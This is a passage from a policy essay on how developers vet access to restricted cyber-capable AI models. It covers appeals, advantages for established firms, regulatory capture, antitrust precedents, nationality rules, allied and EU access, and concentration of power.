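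When a developer can't tell an applicant why it suspects them, somebody else can examine the evidence on the applicant's behalf. Britain has used special advocates, lawyers with security clearance, in some immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. They challenge the secret evidence in a closed hearing. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent, who may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights therefore required the government to give detainees enough information to instruct their advocates effectively. A testing firm refused access would probably get less information, because that case was about people in detention. However, most of a developer's evidence isn't a state secret, so an outside reviewer might need only a confidentiality agreement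 to see it.

Limited access during the review would reduce the damage from secrecy and delay. Anthropic already grants the lower tier in the meantime, which is a good start. A refused hospital could also use Claude Security while it waits. Neither option suits someone whose identity is in doubt, but an honest applicant with a limited tool can wait longer, which gives the reviewer time to phone a client or visit an office.

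The table sets what the two developers offered around the start of December beside what a statute or a professional body could provide.

| Part | Developer, current practice | Government, under a statute | Credentialing body, if one decided access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Email or on-screen result, though some Daybreak approvals vanished without warning | Written decision | Written decision, if its rules require one |
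| Reasons | Anthropic promises none; OpenAI explains plan and account-security problems | Yes, with a summary where evidence is secret | Yes, and it holds few secrets to protect |
| Chance to respond | New application after seven days at Anthropic; another attempt at OpenAI if the screen offers one | Written reply to the evidence | Written reply or hearing |
| Neutral reviewer | Nobody outside the company | Separate official, then a court | Panel, if it excludes the applicant's competitors |
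| Time limit | Targets for most first decisions at Anthropic; no deadline for appeals | Statute can set one, but courts are slow | Its rules can set a short one |
| Remedy | Anthropic can lift a ban; OpenAI's support staff can't change a result | Court can order a new decision | Credential restored, but only for developers that accept it |

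## Whether vetting favours established firms

Vetting can favour established firms in three ways. Gatekeepers may admit large companies first, the cost of qualifying may be harder for small companies to afford, and a developer that sells security products may turn away its competitors. A small testing firm that waits months for access can lose clients to a firm that already has the model, and a successful appeal won't bring those clients back.

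### What early access is worth

The launch partners Anthropic named for Glasswing in April included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all among the largest sellers of security products. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the first cohort as heavily weighted toward large US firms. Small firms had no published process for applying for Mythos until 6 October, 26 weeks after the launch.

In the meantime, outsiders had to use weaker models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing, compares scores on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's best public model scored 38.1. Partners had a clear lead, though outsiders using GPT-5.5 still had a capable model.

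The financial value of that lead is harder to estimate, partly because Anthropic chose the partners. Microsoft would find more flaws than a three-person consultancy with or without Mythos, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would exaggerate the benefit of access.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models the advantage formally. It defines τ as the gap in capability between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, and κ as the share of paying customers who can't get the restricted one. When both are above zero, the restriction creates rents, which are profits above what a competitive market would allow. Competition among the ordinary models doesn't reduce these rents, so they last as long as the developer withholds the restricted one.

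If one in a thousand potential users had Mythos in June, κ was 0.999. The gap τ is small for ordinary programming, which Fable does about equally well, and large for writing exploits. A competing developer can also shrink the gap by releasing an equally good model, and the first developer can't prevent that.

Partners saw marketing value in being chosen. On launch day, CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) advertised the company as a founding member of Glasswing. Its shares rose 6.2% and those of Palo Alto Networks nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Both had dropped by similar amounts in late March, when news of Mythos broke. Investors may simply have been relieved that Anthropic wanted to work with security companies rather than replace them, so the rise doesn't measure the value of access.

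Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, argues that trusted status can protect a business from competitors and help it win government contracts. Her argument is about AI developers that give the US government early access, but it applies fairly well to the customers those developers vet. A bank choosing between two testing firms might treat a place on the partner list as a sign of quality, even though nobody has published the criteria for getting one.

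### Why widely used software came first

The case for putting widely used software first is that it protects the most people. Ee and Kraprayoon themselves suggest reach as one way to set priorities, because cloud companies and managed security providers can improve protection for many customers at once. For example, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. An attacker who got into that software could do more damage.

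That is a strong reason to let CrowdStrike search its own code with Mythos before anyone else gets access, but a weaker reason to let it build Mythos into products for sale before smaller vendors can. A developer could give companies early access to fix their own software, then open commercial use to all qualified vendors on the same day. Anthropic's rules already distinguish between these uses, since a firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients.

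The delay would harm customers waiting for better tools, including hospitals. A few weeks might be tolerable, but six months would use up most of the roughly eight months that defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

### The price of qualifying

Access to Daybreak Blue requires a paid plan and a hardware key. The key costs a few tens of dollars, which is little to a consultant but may matter to a volunteer in a poor country who maintains a software library.

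Organisations spend more, mostly in staff time. To use invented figures, suppose a Red Team application takes 60 hours of work, including collecting certificates, redacting a client report and arranging to replace software keys every seven days. At $100 an hour, that costs $6,000, which is $3,000 per person for a two-person firm and $10 per person for a 600-person firm. Fixed costs typically weigh more heavily on small firms in this way, and the larger firm probably already has an accreditation and a compliance department.

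New firms also face a wait, because Anthropic's alternative route for small firms requires a business registration at least a year old. A tester who leaves a big consultancy to start her own can't use that route at first, but she can get in sooner if her firm has a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. That criterion seems the fairest on Anthropic's list, because it depends on doing the work well rather than paying for an audit.

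Some rules favour small firms. The Red Team tier's 75-user limit leaves most staff at a 500-person testing company without access, while a ten-person company can enrol everyone.

Waiving the hardware key requirement for poorer applicants would make their accounts easier to steal, so it would be better to send them a free key. A credential shared among developers could reduce the larger costs for firms that apply to several of them.

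### Hospitals, utilities and open-source maintainers

In April OpenAI's Sasha Baker told Gold that the company wanted to help everyone who needed cyber defence, not only "the Fortune 50". Approval alone does little for a hospital with no security team, so developers have increasingly turned to offering finished tools. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic is working with security vendors to put Mythos inside the detection and incident-response products that hospitals and utilities already use.

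A hospital that gets access through a vendor Anthropic has approved doesn't have to apply itself, but more of its money then goes to approved vendors. Making access easier for small users can therefore strengthen large suppliers, unless new vendors can get approval as quickly as established ones.

Ee and Kraprayoon expect the market to serve hospitals, utilities and port authorities slowly, because they are a small and fragmented group of customers and vendors have little reason to design products for them. They want public funding, and cite the example of ARPA-H, a US health research agency that is investing more than $40 million in automated flaw-finding and patching for hospitals.

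Open-source maintainers have had more attention from the AI companies:

- In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others.
- In April Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations as part of Glasswing.
- On 21 August Anthropic launched a $35 million fund, the Defender Advantage Fund.
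- On 8 October it opened OSS Scanner, which gives projects that sign up free periodic scans by its strongest models.

OpenAI has an open-source security initiative of its own called Patch the Planet, according to NeuronFeed.

Anthropic's $35 million is in Claude credits, not cash. The credits go to organisations that help maintainers, to be used for patching live flaws, building processes that other projects can copy, and developing designs that resist whole classes of attack. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is starting with a few larger pilot grants, so a volunteer who maintains one small library probably won't receive any credits directly for a while.

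A bigger problem is that credits help most where people are available to use them, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) observes. Anthropic has also been short of people. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that six months of scanning produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the model found nothing new. When the Linux Foundation announced its grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that money alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams. He wanted help sorting and processing the reports.

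### A gatekeeper with products to sell

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer code scanners, Claude Security and Codex Security. Many companies that want restricted models also sell code scanners, so they have to ask a competitor for the model their product needs. They also have to tell that competitor about their services, and a small testing firm may have to supply a sample of client work. Nobody has shown that either developer misused this information, but a developer could easily reassure applicants by keeping the files away from its product teams and letting an auditor check.

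No security vendor appears to have shown publicly that a developer denied it access to a restricted tier because it was a competitor. Glasswing's membership suggests that developers don't exclude competitors, since Google, which makes rival AI models, was a launch partner alongside CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. But excluding those companies would also have caused the most controversy. A start-up that is refused without reasons can't tell whether competition played a part.

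Outside the restricted tiers, developers have cut off customers because of who owned them or was about to buy them. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude models for Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, with a few days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through.

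### Cursor and its new owner

Cursor, another coding tool, had offered OpenAI's models for years when SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI also withheld future models, including Astra, saying that as AI became more capable, the company became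 more accountable for how customers used it.

OpenAI didn't allege that Cursor's users were dangerous. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, points out that they could even have kept using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor with their own access keys. IDC thought the decision had turned model access into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI may still have meant what it said, since a company that believes a customer has broken two contracts has ordinary reasons to avoid a third. But either motive would have led to the same decision, so outsiders had no good way to tell which was behind it.

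OpenAI then changed its mind, extending Cursor's access when the November deadline came and announcing a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will get the GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares. Cursor's owner had not changed since August, so presumably the contract terms, the payment or both had improved.

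SpaceX could negotiate because it is enormous. A ten-person company in Cursor's position would probably have lost the models on 12 November. European law wouldn't have helped it much either, because the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those it drops, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

Vetting can still properly consider who owns a firm. A testing firm that belongs to a foreign intelligence service is dangerous because of its owner. But when a developer's competitor owns the firm, someone other than the developer should judge whether that ownership poses a real danger.

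### Whether an outside body would be fairer

Giving the decision to a government or professional body removes the developer's conflict of interest but may introduce another. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the American economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit, an outcome economists call regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth millions to each established firm, so those firms lobby for it. The cost is spread across many customers, each of whom loses too little to fight it.

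One of his examples concerned trucks, which were taking business from the railways in the 1930s. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so concern for the roads can't explain the difference.

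Established testing firms could lobby for AI rules that sound sensible, such as requiring five years in business or an expensive annual audit. Each rule might improve safety a little while keeping out many competitors. Officials would hear from existing firms but not from firms that haven't been founded yet. However, Stigler's theory doesn't prove that every safety rule is a disguised attempt to limit competition. The conditions that disqualify people from handling pathogens concern criminal charges and similar facts about a person, which give an old laboratory no advantage over a new one. Established firms would find it harder to exploit criteria based on conduct than criteria based on size or age.

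Established firms can capture private standards bodies too, sometimes just by recruiting enough voters. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code most American states adopt, voted on whether to approve plastic conduit for wiring. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the company that led the effort could be made to pay damages under antitrust law. Established firms might find it much easier to fill a body of penetration testers with their own voters.

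Practitioners who already hold official power can also misuse it. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, people who weren't dentists began offering cheaper teeth whitening in shopping malls and salons. Dentists complained, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering these providers and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

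The Federal Trade Commission accused North Carolina's dental board of unfair competition. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law generally exempts states. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not participate in the market itself.

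The ruling covers state boards, so it wouldn't directly govern a federal agency, but the danger it describes also applies to a credentialing body. If working testers hold most of the seats, they will decide who may compete with them, and a government that has only authorised the arrangement isn't supervising it.

### What licensing does to pay and entry

In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger used a telephone survey of about 2,500 American workers. They found that 29% needed a government licence for their jobs, and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than otherwise similar unlicensed workers. Some of that difference may reflect skills the survey didn't capture. Government certification, which awards a title but lets others do the same work, had a much smaller effect on pay.

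Peter Blair and Bobby Chung's *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019) compares the number of people in an occupation on either side of state borders, where local economies are similar but licensing rules differ. Licensing reduced the number of workers by an average of 17% to 27%. This comparison isolates the effect of the law better than a survey of wages does, though some workers may have moved across the border, which would exaggerate the difference.

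These numbers probably overstate the effect an AI credential would have today. An unlicensed dentist can't practise at all, while a penetration tester without Mythos can still work with ordinary tools. The credential is therefore closer to certification, which has only a small effect on pay. Licensing would be a better comparison if clients started to insist on work that only restricted models can do. Even then, open-weight models may end the advantage within a year, whereas unlicensed dentists remain barred indefinitely.

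Neither study was designed to measure whether licensing prevents harm, so neither can show that the harm from losing a fifth of the workers outweighed the benefits. A loss of that size might be justified for tools that help people attack hospitals. But many of the people deterred would be those who defend against such attacks, so the loss would be more serious than it would be for teeth whitening.

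### What competition law allows

A developer acting alone can usually refuse access to anyone it chooses. American antitrust law restricts such refusals mainly when the developer is a monopolist, and rarely even then. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas around Aspen ended a joint ticket it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth, and wouldn't even sell its rival lift tickets at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because giving up profitable sales suggested it wanted to destroy a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen* as at or near the limit of such liability.

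Cursor would have matched part of this pattern, since OpenAI was ending a long and presumably profitable relationship. But OpenAI has strong competitors, whose models Cursor also sold. Mythos Preview arguably had no close competitor, but a small firm that Anthropic refused in April would have had no earlier deal for Anthropic to end. Dominant companies have greater obligations under European law, though whether the refused product is indispensable generally matters there too.

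Developers that act together run a much greater legal risk than those that act alone. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop claimed that the department store next door had persuaded manufacturers such as General Electric not to supply it. The Supreme Court held that such a group boycott would be illegal even though the victim was a single shop whose failure would hardly affect the market. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed never to serve anyone on a shared blacklist, a refused firm could make a similar claim.

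A firm that was refused access wouldn't necessarily win an antitrust suit. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court said that judges should usually weigh the benefits and harms of expelling a member from a purchasing cooperative, unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Developers of the leading models might well control something competitors need, but keeping exploits away from criminals is a far better justification than protecting a department store from competition.

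AI developers can lower their antitrust risk by sharing evidence and letting each company decide for itself how to act on it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had exchanged information about customers who ordered more than their building contracts required or hadn't paid their bills. The US Supreme Court found this lawful because the companies hadn't agreed on how to treat any customer. A shared warning about a testing firm that attacked a hospital could be lawful for the same reason.

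The firm should also get a chance to answer the warning. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their direct lines to a Dallas securities dealer. The exchange had legal authority to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because it had given the dealer no notice or hearing and had refused to explain its decision.

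## How vetting treats allied and other states

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading restricted models. When they or the US government set nationality rules for access, those rules affect applicants worldwide, most of whom cannot vote in the United States and have no comparable model from their own country.

### Four ways to decide where someone comes from

To verify an organisation, OpenAI asks for a photo ID from a country on its permitted list, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. Forrester, a market research firm, expects one purpose to be blocking developers based in rogue countries. OpenAI has also blocked API traffic from China since July 2024.

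Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Since September 2025 it has also refused any company that is more than half owned by businesses based in a country it doesn't serve, wherever the company itself operates. On its face, the rule shuts out Volvo Cars, a Swedish company, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of it. Anthropic said it adopted the rule because Chinese law can compel a parent company to share data or help the intelligence services.

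OpenAI has described its foreign partners in more political terms. Chatham House notes that OpenAI's international project with the US government builds data centres on "democratic AI rails" in countries including Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Hereditary rulers govern the Emirates, so "democratic" here seems to mean friendly to the United States.

The US government's June directive used citizenship, while Anthropic's rules use location and ownership, so the two can give opposite results for the same person. A Chinese citizen working at a hospital in Boston satisfies Anthropic's rules but would have lost access under the directive. An American working in Shanghai would have kept access under the directive, but fails Anthropic's rules. A Swedish engineer at Volvo fails both, though OpenAI would probably accept her passport. All of these tests are rough substitutes for something harder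 to check, such as whether a government could force a user to hand over what the model finds, and none of them establishes whether that user is dangerous.

### The EU's five-month wait

RUSI separates three groups that want access: governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who use it to fix their own systems. A country can have one kind of access without the others. In 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the UK's AI Security Institute wanted access to test models, while European banks wanted it to protect themselves.

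The British institute was the only organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos after the April launch, according to the Slovak report *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (Info.sk, 2026). After weeks of talks, Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. When the European Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, eleven days before the directive arrived, the two sides hadn't settled the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

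Chatham House wrote that the EU lost its access within days of the offer. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) suggests that ENISA had no working account at that point, because the offer only started months of argument over the type and scope of access. The June reports that ENISA already had access were probably describing the offer.

IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that, to get the directive lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, coordinate with the government on releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity immediately. Afterwards, it was still unclear which foreign institutions could have Mythos.

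The EU eventually got part of what it wanted. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1, which was already out. By the start of December, neither the Commission nor Anthropic appears to have announced access to 5.1 or its successor.

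The US government was responsible for only part of the delay. ENISA waited 156 days from the launch of Mythos Preview, and the directive was in force for 18 of them. Anthropic took about 50 days to make an offer. The rest went on negotiation and on uncertainty about what the US government would allow, and outsiders can't tell how much went on each. Private gatekeeping alone would therefore have kept the EU waiting, though probably not until September.

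In mid-June no European bank had Mythos, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. Giving ENISA an account to study the model would not have patched the banks' software. Since October, firms have been able to apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which is evidently open to some foreign applicants because it accepts Britain's CHECK scheme as evidence.

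### The G7 scheme that didn't arrive

Three days after the directive, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed with the US commerce secretary exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' sources said these partners could be countries or companies.

Whether the trusted partners are countries or companies affects who decides which users qualify. If France were the trusted partner, French officials could perhaps decide which French hospitals qualified. If the partners were companies, the United States could choose the hospitals itself, and France would have no formal say.

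At the G7 summit, President Macron of France said he expected progress on broadening access to American AI within weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders that democratic governments should decide how to govern AI, but six of the seven G7 governments had just learned that only the United States could decide who used it.

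There is no public sign that the G7 ever adopted the scheme. A month later, Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, still attributed it to press reports. The leaders did agree to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI. That may help evaluators compare results, but it doesn't give anyone access to a model. When the United States lifted the directive, it ended the ban from which partners wanted an exemption, which presumably made the scheme much less urgent.

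France then proposed a narrower scheme, a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The US government wouldn't join the other six in a joint statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a report from Politico Europe. An anonymous White House official called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* is more positive about the 20 October meeting, where ministers agreed to consider common ways of assessing risk. But France had to publish the outcome as its own summary, and planned to try again in December.

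### Britain's institute loses its place and gets it back

The UK institute had better connections than ENISA but still lost access for a while. In September, Bloomberg reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

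The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House had dropped its request by 12 October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the same day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute then tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security.

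Britain regained access for its evaluators by lobbying. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. Few countries have a monarch who could help in this way, and none has a formal way to appeal. Narayan was confident that the arrangement would hold, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

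The US government reasonably worried that a leak from an evaluator could be worse than a leak from an ordinary customer, because evaluators may receive a model before anyone fully knows what it can do, sometimes with its safeguards off. American officials might want to examine the model first, but a short, fixed delay would be enough for that and much easier to plan around than a private request with no end date.

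Shutting out an evaluator also hurts Americans. The British institute needs only a few accounts, and developers can use its findings to fix problems before launch. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. Access for Britain's defenders is a separate question. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in official systems.

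### Why allies might come first

The best argument for preferring allies is that their governments can help with the vetting. American agencies have few records on a penetration tester who has always lived in Toronto, but Canadian agencies have many. The two countries already share intelligence through the Five Eyes, a partnership with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In October Britain and Canada agreed to use the partnership for sensitive reporting on AI security, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

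Promises from people in allied countries are also easier to enforce. If a tester in Manchester attacks an American hospital, US prosecutors can ask Britain to extradite him, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

Allies are probably less likely than other states to let AI technology leak to an adversary, though other sensitive technology has leaked through allies before. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Both countries belonged to the same Western export control group as the United States.

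Governments can also favor an ally for reasons unrelated to how safely it would use a dangerous capability. In July the US government moved the United Arab Emirates out of an export group that included China and Yemen and into one with European countries, South Korea and India. The Emirates had fought alongside the United States against Iran, and an American official said this showed it was a reliable ally, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The Emirati national security adviser and others had also paid $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denied any conflict of interest. The change concerned chips rather than models, but neither the military support nor the investment shows how well an Emirati company would protect a restricted model.

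The same mixture appears in the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the signatories, who include India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but no EU member. The declaration is about protecting supply chains and doesn't cover who may use a model. If officials used its membership as an access list, the list would include Qatar but not France.

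### What exclusion costs

A software flaw can affect users in many countries, and the people who find flaws live all over the world. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China, privately reported a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that programs worldwide use to keep records. An attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record a certain line of text. Chen's report helped protect American companies along with everyone else. A rule that restricts access by nationality would deny people like him a model that is better at finding bugs.

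The story also contains the best reason for such a rule. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company hadn't promptly told it about the flaw. Chinese regulations require companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days. If Chinese firms had Mythos, their government might regularly learn of flaws before the rest of the world could fix them. This argument is specific to China and doesn't justify refusing a hospital in Brazil or Kenya.

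Refusing all applicants from certain countries is crude even if dangerous applicants are concentrated there. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and vetting catches 90% of them but wrongly refuses 5% of the others. If 2,000 of the applicants, including 10 of the malicious ones, come from countries outside US alliances, an applicant from those countries is four times as likely to be malicious as one from elsewhere.

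- Ordinary vetting of this group stops 9 of the 10 malicious applicants and admits about 1,890 of the 1,990 legitimate ones.
- Refusing the whole group stops all 10 and admits nobody.

The ban therefore turns away about 1,890 legitimate applicants to stop one more malicious one, whereas ordinary vetting turns away 28 for each malicious one it stops. The gatekeeper may be worse at vetting foreigners, whose records it can't see. If it caught only half of the malicious ones, the ban would stop five more and turn away 378 legitimate applicants for each. Even that is true only if malicious applicants admit where they are from, and a state-backed group can hide this by setting up a front company in Delaware.

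People refused access to American models can also turn to other suppliers. RUSI expects restrictions to push countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones that are closing much of the gap. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei is marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration, so even a close American partner is evidently avoiding sole reliance on American models. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, cites the spread of Chinese models and the launch of a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization as reasons for Washington to promote its own exports harder. Cutting off access suddenly makes those exports less attractive to buyers.

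China's government has objected to the division between allies and other states. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be no "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily also attacked the pact in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China is hardly neutral, since it gains customers whenever other countries feel shut out. But *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, published in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, raised a similar issue when it asked who determines which states and companies can be trusted. Saudi Arabia buys a lot of American technology and is not a G7 member.

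Dependence also gives the United States bargaining power. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. Officials could use that power in a dispute over tariffs or digital taxes, even without an explicit threat.

Several governments have responded by trying to build their own models. The European Commission has proposed a law to expand computing capacity, British defence firms are working on what they call a fully sovereign frontier model, and Chile helped to launch Latam-GPT for Latin America. RUSI doubts that any of these will bring full independence. One that did would protect its home country from a foreign cut-off, but it would also add another developer deciding who gets access, so a malicious applicant refused by every American developer could try a French one.

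### Whether another arrangement would have been fairer

The table gives estimates of how four arrangements would treat different kinds of applicant. The first column mostly describes what Anthropic did or what its rules imply, and the other columns are guesses.

| Applicant | Developer decides | US government list | Mutual recognition | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (evaluator) | In from April | In or out, as US policy changes | In, if the deal covers evaluators | In, as a member's institute |
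| ENISA (evaluator) | Offer after about 50 days | Later than Britain | In, if the EU joins | In, if the EU joins |
| German hospital (defender) | Can apply, or use a limited product | After American hospitals | Germany vets it | Germany vets it |
| Kenyan testing firm (defender) | Can apply, with fewer familiar credentials | Probably near the end | Out until Kenya joins | Kenya vets it, if it meets the conditions |
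| Volvo Cars (defender) | Out, because of its owner | Probably out | Sweden decides, unless the deal has an ownership rule | Sweden decides, under shared conditions |

Under mutual recognition, each country vets its own applicants and the others accept the result. Governments already do something similar for computer products. Through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than 30 countries, including India and Turkey, accept each other's security certificates, but only up to a modest level of testing. An AI agreement could have a similar limit. For example, German approval might give an applicant access to the defensive tier of an American model, while the developer and the US government still reviewed applicants for attack tools themselves.

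Military trade offers a closer precedent. In 2024 the US State Department decided that Australia's and Britain's export controls were comparable to its own. It dropped the licence requirement for much of the defence technology transferred between approved organisations in the three countries, but kept a list of exceptions. The exemption is based on the quality of a country's controls, which is a better criterion than whether the country is an ally, though so far only two very close allies have met it.

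Mutual recognition of vetting is only as reliable as the least careful country's checks. If one country approved anyone with a business registration, front companies would set up there. Member countries would need to inspect each other's vetting, perhaps with fake applications like those American investigators sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and suspend any country that failed.

Nobody has yet agreed on anything like this for AI users. Britain and Canada come closest, with a plan for common standards that would let each country recognise good AI security practices, though not credentials for people. Recognition alone wouldn't have prevented the June directive, because the US government would have kept its export powers. To protect a German hospital from a sudden cut-off, an agreement would have to require the US government to give notice and reasons before suspending access, at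 least outside an emergency.

An international body could admit countries on conditions that any of them could meet. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Its 193 members may transfer the most dangerous chemicals on its lists only to one another and only for a few purposes, such as medical research. A national authority in each country oversees the laboratories, and international inspectors check the countries. Kenya can qualify by accepting the same rules as Germany. But membership doesn't guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's own investigators later blamed its air force for chemical attacks.

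The bodies governments have proposed for AI wouldn't vet users. Canada's AI minister wants a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Canada's prime minister compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Such a board could give evaluators outside the United States a stronger claim to see new models, but defenders would still have to apply to the developers. It would also need American cooperation, and in October the US government wouldn't endorse even a working group.

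## Whether capability ends up in too few hands

Restricting access to a model also gives more power to those who have it. Whoever controls access can keep a capability for itself and its allies, and if the capability is strong enough, that group can spy on, sabotage or intimidate everyone else. This danger is separate from the commercial advantage of early access, which can help a testing firm take its rivals' clients but doesn't give it the power to arrest people or cancel an election.

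Suppose one interior ministry had the only model that could break into most software. Even if every outsider it approved to use the model were honest, the ministry itself could read the opposition's messages, identify a journalist's sources and shut down a broadcaster on election night.

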